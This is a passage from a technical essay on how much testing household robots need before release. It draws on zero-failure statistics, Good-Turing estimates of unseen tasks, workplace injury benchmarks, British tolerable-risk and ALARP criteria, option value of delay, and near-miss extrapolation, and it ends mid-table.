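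Testing each class separately solves this but takes K times as many tasks as one pooled test, because each of the K classes needs about 3/p clean tasks. With 20 classes and a target of 1 in 10,000, the requirement rises from 30,000 tasks to 600,000. To have 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once, an assessor can divide the permitted 5% error among them, which raises the requirement for each class to about 6/p and the total to 1.2 million. Testing by class makes the claim hold for any mix of those classes, even if an owner asks only for help with the chair, because an average of rates below p is also below p.

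### Tasks that nobody listed

No list of classes will cover everything that people ask a general-purpose robot to do, or everything it encounters while doing it. A robot sent to clear up after a party might throw away someone's medicine or knock over a hot barbecue. A simple table of past requests gives such cases no probability, because it divides all the probability among the kinds already seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the total probability of the unseen kinds the "missing probability mass".

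I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a log contains n requests and f₁ kinds of request appear in it exactly once, the probability that the next request will be of a new kind is about

f₁ / n

This holds because a kind of request with probability q appears exactly once in n requests with probability n·q·(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q·(1 − q)^(n−1). The probability that this kind is absent from the log and then comes next is q·(1 − q)^n, which is nearly the same when q is small. Summing over all kinds gives the estimate.

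Suppose a pilot logs 10,000 requests, and 150 kinds of request appear only once. Then about 1.5% of future requests will be of a kind not seen in the pilot, so a home that gives the robot three tasks a day will ask for something new about every three weeks. This estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its mean squared error at about 0.61/n for the least favourable distribution, where n is the number of requests. With 10,000 requests, the typical error for that distribution is about 0.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 61 million requests.

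The estimate also covers only the total probability of new kinds of task. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, the probability of each unseen event is a separate question, so the 1.5% could consist of a few fairly common kinds or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous they are either. If the robot harms someone in 1 of every 1,000 tasks of a new kind, those tasks alone contribute about 1 harm per 67,000 tasks overall, however safe the familiar ones are.

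First encounters in the log offer some evidence about that danger. If the 10,000 requests covered 900 kinds, the robot faced a new kind 900 times. If none of those encounters caused harm, the zero-failure rule would support a rate of at most 1 harm in 300 tasks of a new kind. With new kinds making up 1.5% of use, they would cause at most 1 harm in 20,000 tasks overall. This is probably optimistic, because common kinds tend to turn up first and later ones are likely to be stranger.

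An assessor can apply the same estimate to dangerous kinds of request alone. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) does this by counting only the "interesting" items that have appeared once. If 12 of the 150 requests that appeared once involved flames, blades or lifting a person, new kinds of dangerous request would make up about 0.12% of future use, or 1 in 830. This estimate depends on whoever sorts the log recognising which requests are dangerous.

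All of these figures depend on what counts as one kind of task. Washing a cup could be a single kind, or washing a cracked glass with a child in the room could count separately. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure the share of use that falls in kinds with too few examples, and show that it grows as the kinds become narrower. When they divided 14 physical activities by body tilt and intensity of movement, they got 78 kinds, and those with too few examples made up a larger share of the same data. In a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, about 95% had a code with fewer than five cases. Broad kinds make coverage look better than it is, while with very narrow ones almost every task counts as new. A sensible compromise is to divide tasks until those within each kind are about equally dangerous.

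The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that requests are independent draws from a stable pattern of use. If one family makes the same odd request every week, that request no longer counts as one seen only once, even though it might be new to every other home.

### How closely a test resembles real use

For the kinds that testers do know about, they can measure how far a test's mix is from the real one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance. If πₖ is the share of category k in the test and θₖ is its share in real use, the distance is

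D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

One approach compares two mixes of tasks using a measure that runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. It also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each mix lies from the average of the two. Because nobody knows the real mix exactly, the approach combines limited observations with a range of prior beliefs to give an interval for each measure. A wide interval is a sign that more data from real use is needed.

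A small distance can still hide a large difference in danger. If testers had used the original household mix and the owner then adopted the new one, D would be only 0.04, yet the harm rate would be 3.6 times higher. The difference between the two rates can be as large as

D × (λ_max − λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the highest and lowest rates of any class. Here that is 0.04 multiplied by nearly 1 in 2,000, or about 20 harms per million tasks, which is the whole of the increase. Representativeness therefore matters most when some tasks are much more dangerous than others.

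The number of categories also grows quickly with the number of factors. The car example in the 2025 paper has five factors with two values each, such as day or night and light or heavy traffic, which makes 32 categories. Ten such factors would make 1,024, and a home has far more than ten things that can vary.

### Which units to use

There is a good case for reporting a few units of exposure, because different people need different ones. Injuries per hour with a person within reach matter most to someone who shares a room with the robot. A buyer with a fixed amount of work needs injuries per task for each class of task, and an engineer needs failures per demand on the safety function. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the policies ranked in the same order per run and per event, but the hazards did not. Collisions were the most frequent breach, while contamination lasted longest. A maker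 with several units to choose from could pick the most flattering one after the trial, so it should commit to its units beforehand.

Standards may eventually settle some of this. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft Chinese guideline calls for these standards by 2028, including methods for testing and evaluation. Memmesheimer and colleagues are sceptical of a fixed set of measures. For three years they evaluated robots that cleaned a park and a pedestrian underpass and helped visitors in a library, and they found that direct numerical comparison remained limited. They recommend a shared procedure for choosing and documenting measures, with safety compulsory.

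Hours are still useful as a crude common unit. They work for any robot, safety engineers already use them, and workplace injury statistics are often based on them. An hourly rate is much more informative if it covers only the time when the robot is moving near people, and if the maker also publishes the number and mix of tasks so that others can convert it to a rate per task.

Restricting the tasks a robot accepts can reduce both its harm rate and the testing it needs. If the household robot refused to help people out of chairs, its harm rate would fall from 7.7 to 2.7 per million tasks, and testers would have one fewer class of task to cover. Refusing unfamiliar requests would also reduce the unseen share, though the robot would fail more tasks and be less general. But restricting requests doesn't limit the conditions the robot encounters. For example, it may be permitted to clear the table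 and find a lit candle there.

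## Setting the target from human injury rates

Kalra and Paddock took their target for automated cars from the death rate of human drivers. For other work, the closest equivalent is the workplace injury rate, which many governments publish every year. The United States calculates its rates from hours worked, so they convert directly into robot-hours.

### From a worker's year to robot-hours

American employers report their injury cases and the total hours their employees worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency, turns these into cases per 100 full-time workers:

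rate = (N / EH) × 200,000

N is the number of cases and EH is the number of hours worked. A full-time year is 2,000 hours (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), so 100 full-time workers work 200,000 hours a year. Roughly, a case is "recordable" if it needs more than first aid. Deaths are much rarer, so the bureau reports deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, who work 200 million hours a year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a rate of 2.3 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2025, or one per 87,000 hours worked. Illnesses account for about 0.1 of the 2.3. For deaths, the bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, or one per 61 million hours worked.

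The zero-failure rule requires about three times the average interval between failures. If r is the published rate, the hours a robot must work without a case are therefore

600,000 / r for cases per 100 workers, and 600 million / r for deaths per 100,000

| Benchmark | Published rate | Robot-hours needed without a case (95% confidence) | Time for 1,000 robots running without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
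| US private industry, recordable cases, 2025 | 2.3 per 100 | 261,000 | 11 days |
| US manufacturing, recordable cases, 2025 | 2.5 per 100 | 240,000 | 10 days |
| US warehousing and storage, injuries only, 2025 | 4.4 per 100 | 136,000 | 6 days |
| US health care and social assistance, recordable cases, 2025 | 3.2 per 100 | 188,000 | 8 days |
| US deaths, all work, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 | 182 million | 21 years |
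| EU deaths, 2022 | 1.66 per 100,000 | 361 million | 41 years |
| British deaths, 2025/26 | 0.37 per 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 185 years |

The American release does not list home care separately, so the table uses the nearest category, health care and social assistance. The EU rate comes from Euronews (2025), and the British rate comes from *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Both rates are per worker rather than per full-time equivalent, so the table assumes that each worker works 2,000 hours a year. Many work less, so the true hourly rates are somewhat higher and the robot-hours needed are somewhat lower.

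Testing against the injury rate is realistic for a moderately large fleet. Suppose a pilot in 1,000 households, like the one in San Francisco, sent a robot to each home for two hours a week. The robots would work 104,000 hours a year, and two and a half years without an injury could show that they match the American injury rate. Showing that they match the death rate would take about 1,750 years without a death.

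The trials described earlier are far too short to show that a robot meets even the injury benchmark. If the household robot's 300 tasks took 20 minutes each, they add up to 100 hours, which supports a rate of at most one injury per 33 hours, or 6,000 per 100 full-time workers in the official unit. Figure's robot ran for 1,250 hours at the BMW plant. In American transport equipment manufacturing, where the rate is 2.9 per 100, a person has about a 98% chance of working that many hours without a recordable case. Showing that the robot matches that rate would take about 165 deployments of the same length, all without an injury.

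### Which workers to compare with

The meaning of "as safe as a human worker" depends heavily on the country. The American death rate is nine times the British one, so showing that a robot matches British workers rather than American ones would take nine times as many hours. Part of the gap exists because the British figure leaves out deaths on public roads, at sea and in the air, which HSE assigns to other agencies. Without road, air and water accidents, the American rate would fall to about 2.4 per 100,000, still more than six times the British rate. The two countries also have different mixes of jobs.

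The choice of year changes the requirement much less. According to the bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026), the American death rate stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 from 2015 to 2024, so the requirement varies only between 182 million and 162 million hours.

Comparing injury rates per hour also favours a slow robot, because it spends more hours on the same work. If a robot takes three times as long as a person to clean a kitchen, the assessor should make the hourly target three times stricter or convert it to a rate per task.

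### Harm suffered and harm caused

A more basic problem with using workplace statistics as a benchmark is that they count harm to workers, while the concern with a robot is harm to the people around it. The rate includes a cleaner's injury from falling off a ladder, but not a child's injury from a pan the cleaner drops. A robot that falls off a ladder hurts nobody unless it lands on someone.

Most of the 5,070 American workplace deaths in 2024 have little to do with what a household robot might do to people. They include 1,937 deaths from transport accidents, 844 from falls, slips and trips, 470 homicides, 263 suicides and 410 drug or alcohol overdoses. Many of these risks to the worker would disappear if a robot took over the work. Other categories are closer to what a robot might do, such as striking someone, trapping them or dropping something on them.

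The table below shows the requirement recalculated for these narrower categories. Americans worked about 307 billion hours in 2024, judging by the number of deaths and the death rate.

| Deaths counted | Deaths in a year | Hours worked per death | Robot-hours needed without a death | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, all causes | 5,070 | 61 million | 182 million | 21 years |
| US, struck by a falling, flying or swinging object | 357 | 861 million | 2.6 billion | 295 years |
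| US, struck, caught or crushed by running powered equipment | 213 | 1.4 billion | 4.3 billion | 490 years |
| US, non-violent contact with another person | 6 | 51 billion | 154 billion | 17,500 years |
| Britain, members of the public killed in work accidents | 104 | 655 million | 2.0 billion | 224 years |

The row for contact with another person is far too narrow, even though it looks like the fairest comparison with a robot that bumps into people. It omits people hurt by a colleague's forklift or a dropped tool, and it counts only victims who were at work. It also includes cases in which nobody knows whether the contact was deliberate.

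The British count of deaths among the public is the best of these comparators because it covers people harmed by someone else's work. Its flaws are that railways accounted for 32 of the 104 deaths and that it excludes patients and users of care services in England, whose deaths a different regulator handles. A care robot would spend most of its time with those people.

Except in the row for contact with another person, the narrower benchmarks are 11 to 24 times stricter than the overall American death rate. A narrower benchmark is also stricter in Europe. Eurostat's *Accidents at work* (2024) attributes 27.4% of fatal accidents in 2022 to loss of control of a machine, tool, or transport or handling equipment. Using that share of the EU death rate as the target would require about 1.3 billion hours.

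These numbers probably make the target too strict, because they include the hours of everyone who works. An office worker adds 2,000 hours a year to the total and spends almost none of them near heavy machinery. If only a tenth of working hours involved powered equipment, the death rate for those hours would be ten times higher, and the requirement would fall from 4.3 billion hours to 430 million. Nobody publishes the hours people spend beside machines, so this correction is a guess. Still, a robot that only matches the overall death rate of workers could be much more dangerous to bystanders than the person it replaces.

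### Missing reports and different people

Official records also miss some injuries. Bulgaria recorded fewer than 100 non-fatal accidents per 100,000 workers in 2022, compared with 1,506 across the EU, yet Euronews lists its workplace death rate among the three highest. Most of Bulgaria's non-fatal accidents probably go unreported, since its workplaces are unlikely to be both unusually deadly and 15 times safer than average for lesser accidents. A robot would need at least 6 million hours without an accident to match Bulgaria's recorded rate, but only about 400,000 to match the EU's.

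The gap in American records is harder to judge, because the available figures provide little evidence that employers miss many cases. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* estimates that 2.4 work injuries per 100 workers led to a medical consultation in 2024, while private employers recorded about 2.3 cases per 100 full-time equivalent workers. The totals differ more, at 3.95 million and about 2.5 million, largely because the council's estimate covers 162 million workers and the employers' count covers the equivalent of about 108 million full-time ones.

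Unreported injuries make people look safer than they are, which makes a target based on human injury rates harder for a robot to meet. A robot that logs every contact could look worse than a cleaner who hurts just as many people but never reports it. A fair comparison would use the same definition of injury for robots and people, such as an injury that a doctor treated. Robot makers also have an incentive to under-report, so someone other than the maker should decide what counts as an injury.

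Homes contain people who rarely appear in workplace records, such as small children and the very old. A push from a robot that might only bruise a warehouse worker could break an 85-year-old's hip. Even among British workers, those aged 65 and over die in work accidents at four times the average rate, although their jobs may explain part of the difference.

Records of accidents at home would match the setting better, but they include many accidents that a robot would neither cause nor prevent. Also, no employer counts the hours people spend on chores at home. An assessor could divide hospital cases by chore hours from time-use surveys, but the result would depend heavily on which accidents count as chore accidents.

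### Injuries from robots already at work

Another option is to compare new robots with the ones already in factories. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions of fatal work accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", because the official injury codes did not separate robots from other machines. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and 24 happened during maintenance. He thinks the search probably missed some cases.

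Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, or about 1.3 a year. *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025) reports 393,700 industrial robots in American factories. Together, these figures give about one death a year per 300,000 robots, a tenth of the death rate for workers. The real rate was higher because fewer robots were at work in most of those years.

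Even a correct figure would be a poor target for a household robot, because traditional industrial robots mostly work in cages, away from people. If someone is within reach for only 1% of a robot's running time, the death rate per hour of shared time could be up to 100 times the rate per running hour.

Studies of non-fatal injuries give a better idea of how robots hurt people. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. A humanoid with moving arms and a moving base could presumably cause both kinds of injury.

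Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined a larger set of 1,076 injury claims, many of them minor.

| Outcome of the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Medical care only, or at most 7 days off work | 917 |
| At least 8 days off work, permanent disability or death | 159 |
| of which permanent total disability | 6 |
| of which death | 1 |

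The robot did not cause all of these injuries. About a fifth were strains and similar injuries from activities such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and in 202 claims the robot was unpowered. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. The researchers suggest better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate a rate because they lacked reliable employee counts. The records also omit most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and workers who never filed a claim, for example because they feared retaliation.

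A trial could observe minor injuries much sooner than deaths, but using the ratio of one death per 1,076 claims to predict deaths from minor injuries would be very uncertain, because the ratio is based on a single death. At 95% confidence, the true ratio could be anywhere from about one death in 190 claims to one in 42,000. The ratio for a household robot could also be different, because only 64 of the claims involved mobile robots and all the claimants were workers.

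Other countries have similar records. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. These studies are useful for listing hazards, but none provides the number of injuries per hour that a robot spends near a person, which a target for a household robot would need.

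### As safe as a person, or safer

The simplest position is that a robot is safe enough if it causes no more harm than the person who would otherwise do the work. A stricter standard could delay a robot that would reduce harm overall, since the robot also keeps the worker away from the job's dangers. There is some evidence of this effect in factories. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers.

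The objection is that the harm may fall on different people. Suppose a cleaner suffers one injury per 87,000 hours and never hurts anyone else. If a robot replaces the cleaner and injures someone in the home at the same rate, the total number of injuries stays the same. But the cleaner was an adult who accepted the risk for pay, while the robot might injure a child who never agreed to it.

A regulator could instead require a robot to be several times safer than a person. This would allow for some of the errors in the benchmark, but the hours of testing would rise in proportion. For a target five times stricter than the American rates, a robot would need 1.3 million hours without a recordable injury, which 1,000 robots running continuously could complete in 54 days. It would need 909 million hours without a death, which would take the same 1,000 robots 104 years.

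HSE's experience with domestic gas suggests that a low average risk does not always satisfy people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the annual risk of death from gas in Britain in the late 1990s at about 1 in 1.5 million. Gas accidents still caused public concern, particularly when landlords had skipped cheap safety checks, and HSE responded with firm enforcement. People may react similarly if a robot injures someone after its maker left out an inexpensive safeguard. The gas example is evidence that blame and fairness matter to people, but it does not show that they hold a machine to a higher standard than a person doing the same job.

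### Tolerable risk

HSE's own criteria start from the risk to an individual instead of a comparison with human workers. They grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and said that the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion. HSE divides risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two limits is tolerable if the people responsible have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

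The upper limit is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. The average American worker's risk, about 1 in 30,000, falls between these limits. HSE also advises planning authorities against significant housing developments near hazardous plants if the annual risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000. It applies somewhat different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes.

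To convert an annual risk into robot-hours, an assessor must know how long people spend near the robot. If a person spends T hours a year near the robot and the acceptable annual risk of death is R, the robot may cause at most one death per T/R hours that a person spends near it. The table assumes that T is 1,000 hours, or a little under three hours a day.

| Criterion | Annual risk of death | Hours near the person per death | Robot-hours needed without a death | Time for 1,000 robots |
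|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Threshold for advising against housing | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 300 million | 34 years |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

A robot that killed people at the average death rate of American workers, once in 61 million hours, would meet the upper limit but not the housing threshold. In a million homes with one person each, such robots would kill about 16 people a year, compared with 100 for robots exactly at the upper limit.

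The upper limit is a weak standard for a household robot. HSE derived its limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and says that they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. The 1 in 10,000 figure applies to people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", such as those living near a power station. That justification is hard to apply to a robot that vacuums for its owner. The housing threshold is a better model, because refusing permission for something new is usually easier than removing it later.

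Limits on individual risk can also allow many deaths in total. If four people split the time near a robot equally, it could kill four times as often per hour before anyone exceeded the limit as it could if one person spent all that time near it. A regulator should therefore also check the expected number of deaths across the fleet.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", so meeting a numerical target is not enough in the middle region. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the test with a Court of Appeal ruling from 1949. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent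 an explosion that could kill 150 people.

The test favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does, because a safeguard can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. It does not require zero risk, and HSE accepts that some harm will still occur. No formula determines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but the larger the risk, the more an owner must be prepared to spend.

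In most cases, inspectors check whether an employer follows recognised good practice. If a new technology has none, the employer has to compare the benefit of each possible safeguard with its cost. For a household robot, that could mean estimating how much soft padding or a lower speed near children would reduce injuries. This is often easier than measuring the robot's overall injury rate, because engineers can measure in a laboratory how much padding reduces the force of a collision, without waiting for injuries to occur.

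The comparison may give a different result for robots already in use. HSE accepts that upgrading older equipment to modern standards is not always reasonably practicable, so a maker might have to fit better padding to new robots but not to those it has already sold. A lower speed limit needs only a software update, and the cost of that update would rarely justify leaving older robots without it.

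## How irreversible harm raises the requirement

An irreversible failure causes harm that nobody can undo at a reasonable cost, such as a death, a lasting injury or a house fire. A robot that could cause one is harder to clear for several reasons. The most important is that people tolerate such failures only at a very low rate.

If an owner accepts an expected loss of one cent per task from each kind of accident, the tolerated rate for each kind is one cent divided by the cost of one such accident. The zero-failure rule then gives the number of accident-free tasks needed.

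| Accident | Cost | Tolerated rate | Clean tasks needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken plate | $10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Ruined floor | $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Kitchen fire | $300,000 | 1 in 30 million | 90 million |

The fire costs 30,000 times as much as the plate, so showing that fires stay within their tolerated rate takes 30,000 times as many tasks. A death doesn't fit in this table because no payment restores a life, which is one reason regulators such as HSE set limits on the risk of death directly.

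### How much confidence to require

Severe harm is also a reason to be surer before release. Let B be the gain from releasing a robot that meets its required rate, and L the loss from releasing one that doesn't. If C is the probability that the robot meets the requirement, release brings an expected gain of C·B and an expected loss of (1 − C)·L. The gain is at least as large as the loss when

C ≥ L / (L + B)

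A loss 19 times as large as the gain calls for 95%, and a loss 999 times as large calls for 99.9%. Using C as the confidence level in the zero-failure rule gives

n = ln(1 + L/B) / p

The table applies this to a target of 1 harmful failure in 10,000 tasks.

| Loss divided by gain | Confidence needed | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6,900 |
| 19 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 69,000 |
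| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 138,000 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the required number of tasks by about 2.3, from 3.0/p to 6.9/p, where p is the target rate of harm. Making the target ten times stricter multiplies the number by ten, from 30,000 to 300,000 tasks at 95% confidence. The target rate therefore affects the requirement far more than the confidence level does.

Lowering the required confidence level shortens the test. For the American road death rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 50% confidence requires 64 million miles without a death, while 99% confidence requires 422 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to shorten road tests, rates this method well for ease of calculation but poorly for validity.

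The rule has two weaknesses. It needs the probability that this particular robot is good enough, which a confidence level alone does not provide, and very high values of C are justified only if the test is sound. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance that the test missed the dangerous part of real use can't justify a C of 99.9999%, however long the test ran. The loss L depends on how many homes have the robot before its maker discovers the problem, so a small first release reduces L.

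### Harm during the test

A trial in real homes puts people at risk. A robot with a failure rate of p causes n·p harmful failures on average in n tasks, or three over the 3/p tasks that the zero-failure rule requires. If the failure is a death, a robot exactly at the limit would kill three people on average during the trial. A trial at 99.9% confidence would raise that average to about seven.

Testers would presumably stop at the first death, so a single trial would usually cause no more than one death. But the maker may then change something and start again. If the changes have no effect, a robot whose rate of harmful failures is exactly at the limit would fail 19 such trials on average before passing one, and each failed trial would end in a harmful failure.

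Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending the trial after a failure raises the chance of passing a bad system. A trial of 4.7/p tasks that allows one failure is valid only if testers choose it in advance. If they plan for 3/p tasks and extend to 4.7/p only after a failure, a robot with a failure rate of exactly p will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Whether a test adds harm depends on what the robot replaces. Over RAND's 5 billion test miles, cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 11 fewer deaths, so the test would save lives if people would have made those trips anyway. A robot that vacuums replaces work that rarely hurts bystanders, so most of the injuries it causes would not have happened otherwise.

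Supervision can prevent some of the harm. Google's test cars had trained operators ready to take control, and Kalra and Paddock describe how developers worked out afterwards what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) still treats testing on public roads as a significant risk in itself. In a kitchen, a supervisor with a stop button could halt a robot moving towards a child, but probably could not catch a pan it had already dropped.

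### The value of waiting

Irreversible harm can also justify a delay even when the expected benefits of release exceed the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher developed this argument for natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a landowner could turn into farmland. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, but leaving it standing keeps both choices open while people learn what the forest is worth.

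Suppose a maker believes there is a 90% chance that its robot is safe. A safe robot brings benefits worth $10 million a year for two years. An unsafe one soon causes irreversible harm worth $100 million, and the maker withdraws it. The expected values, in millions of dollars, are

release now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

wait a year, then release only if safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting a year is better by another $1 million, provided that the year reveals whether the robot is safe. If the maker could repair the harm for $20 million, releasing now would be worth $16 million and would be better than waiting. Releasing now and waiting are worth the same when the harm costs $90 million.

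Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the value of the information that arrives during the delay. If R is the result of releasing in the second year, the option value is

E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

where E is the expected value. The first term is what the maker can expect if it learns the truth before deciding, which is 9. The second is what it can expect if it has to decide blind. Blind release would lose $1 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so the maker would not release and the second term is 0. The information is therefore worth $9 million. This value can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it. Waiting beats immediate release by only $1 million because it also gives up the first year's benefits.

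The OECD points out that delay has no benefit if nobody can learn anything by waiting. Rare failures come close to this case. Suppose an unsafe robot causes its disaster once in a million tasks, and the maker can test only 300,000 tasks in the year. An unsafe robot would pass that test 74% of the time, so the value of waiting falls from $9 million to about $1.6 million, below the $8 million from releasing now. Waiting would become the better choice only if the test covered about 2.3 million tasks. Delay is therefore least useful against the rarest harms, unless the maker can learn about them faster than by waiting for them to happen.

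### When delay costs lives

Delay can also cause irreversible harm if the technology would have saved lives in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents this argument, based on a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million American lives and the late ones 580,000. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

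Much of this depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them. In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than people by 2035, five years before the delayed cars go on sale. If developers could make the same progress with test fleets and simulation, waiting would do less harm. The model also assumes that the cars' safety at release is known. Koopman and Wagner object that nobody knows this, so cars released early could kill more people than human drivers do. Kalra thought the best time was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and says this had no influence on the work.

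The argument is much weaker for most household robots because there are fewer deaths to prevent. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If household robots replaced a billion hours of paid work a year and prevented every worker death in those hours, a year's delay would lead to about 16 deaths at the average American workplace fatality rate. That estimate is probably too high, since transport accidents cause more than a third of workplace deaths and a robot that cleans kitchens would prevent few of them.

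The case for early release is stronger when a robot takes over work that already kills or injures many people and there is good evidence that it would do less harm. This might apply to a robot that enters burning buildings or one that reliably prevents frail people from falling. In the decision rule, B includes the harm that early release would prevent. If B is as large as L, a 50% chance that the robot meets its requirement is enough to justify release.

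### Splitting the rate

One way to estimate the rate of irreversible failures faster is to split it into the number of failures per task and the share of those failures that become irreversible. If the household robot drops or knocks over something in 1 task out of 100, and 1 in 1,000 of those accidents causes a lasting injury, the rate of lasting injuries is 1 in 100,000 tasks.

The split saves no testing if testers simply wait for failures, even though ordinary failures are common. To show that at most 1 in 1,000 failures causes a lasting injury, they need 3,000 failures without one. At one failure per 100 tasks, that takes 300,000 tasks, as many as testing the combined rate directly. In general, if f is the failure rate and s is the share of failures that become irreversible, the test takes (3/s)/f tasks, or 3/(s·f).

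The split test is slightly worse, because both estimates can be wrong. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the permitted errors add up, so an assessor who wants 95% confidence overall might allow a 2.5% chance of error in each part. Estimating the share then takes about 3,700 failures instead of 3,000, or about 370,000 tasks.

Testers need far fewer tasks when they can cause failures deliberately without hurting anyone. They could make the robot drop a pan of cold water beside a dummy and measure where the water lands. At one drop a minute, 3,700 drops would take about 62 hours. Measuring the ordinary failure rate would also be fairly quick, since 80 failures in 10,000 tasks would show with 97.5% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. The whole test would take 10,000 ordinary tasks and 3,700 staged failures instead of 300,000 tasks.

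Car engineers already split rates in this way. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448, a standard for driving systems that can cause harm without any part breaking, divides the path from a mistake to an injury. Applied to the pan, it would give

rate of harm = rate of dropped pans × P(someone is within reach of the spill) × P(they can't avoid it) × P(the injury is lasting)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With a dropped pan once in 1,000 tasks and probabilities of 1 in 5, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 lasting injury in 100,000 tasks.

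Multiplying separate averages can give a result that is far too low if the factors are linked. A robot may drop pans more often when a toddler is pulling at it, which is also when a spill does most harm. The probabilities can also change with the software. In an example from Betschinske and colleagues, an emergency braking system sometimes predicts a collision that isn't coming, and sometimes brakes as a result. False predictions are more frequent than false braking, but engineers still need extra data to estimate how often one leads to the other. They can use recordings from an older system only if they show that the older system produces the same mix of false predictions as the new one.

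Staged failures have a similar weakness. A pan that slips from the gripper in a laboratory may fall differently from one the robot swings into a cupboard door. Testers can also stage only the failures they have thought of, so staging failures gives little evidence about fires that start in ways they did not expect.

### Near misses and extrapolation

Near misses provide evidence without staged tests. Koopman and Wagner recommend that developers investigate every near miss, because near misses are usually much more common than accidents and fixing their causes can raise confidence before anyone is hurt. To estimate the rate of harm from a count of near misses, an assessor also needs to know how often a near miss turns into an accident.

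Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, estimates this from how close the near misses came. Suppose a robot logs every occasion when its moving arm comes within 5 cm of a person. In the standard model for such data, the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that one of these near misses ends in contact is

(1 + 5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale in centimetres, and ξ describes how quickly very close approaches become rare. When σ is 1 cm, small changes in ξ have a very large effect.

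| Shape ξ | Near misses that end in contact |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | none |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 1 in 148 |
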